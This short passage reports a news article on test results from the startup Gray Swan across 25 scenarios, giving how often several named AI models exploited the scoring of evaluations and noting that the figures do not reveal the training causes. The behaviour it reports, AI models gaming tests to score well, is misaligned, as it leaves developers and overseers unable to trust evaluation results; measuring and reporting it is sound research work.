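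Current models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from 25 test scenarios by the startup Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, did so 62.8% of the time, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, 50.9%. These figures measure how finished models behave when a test can be gamed, but they don't show how far each company optimised against a preference reward model or whether doing so caused the cheating.
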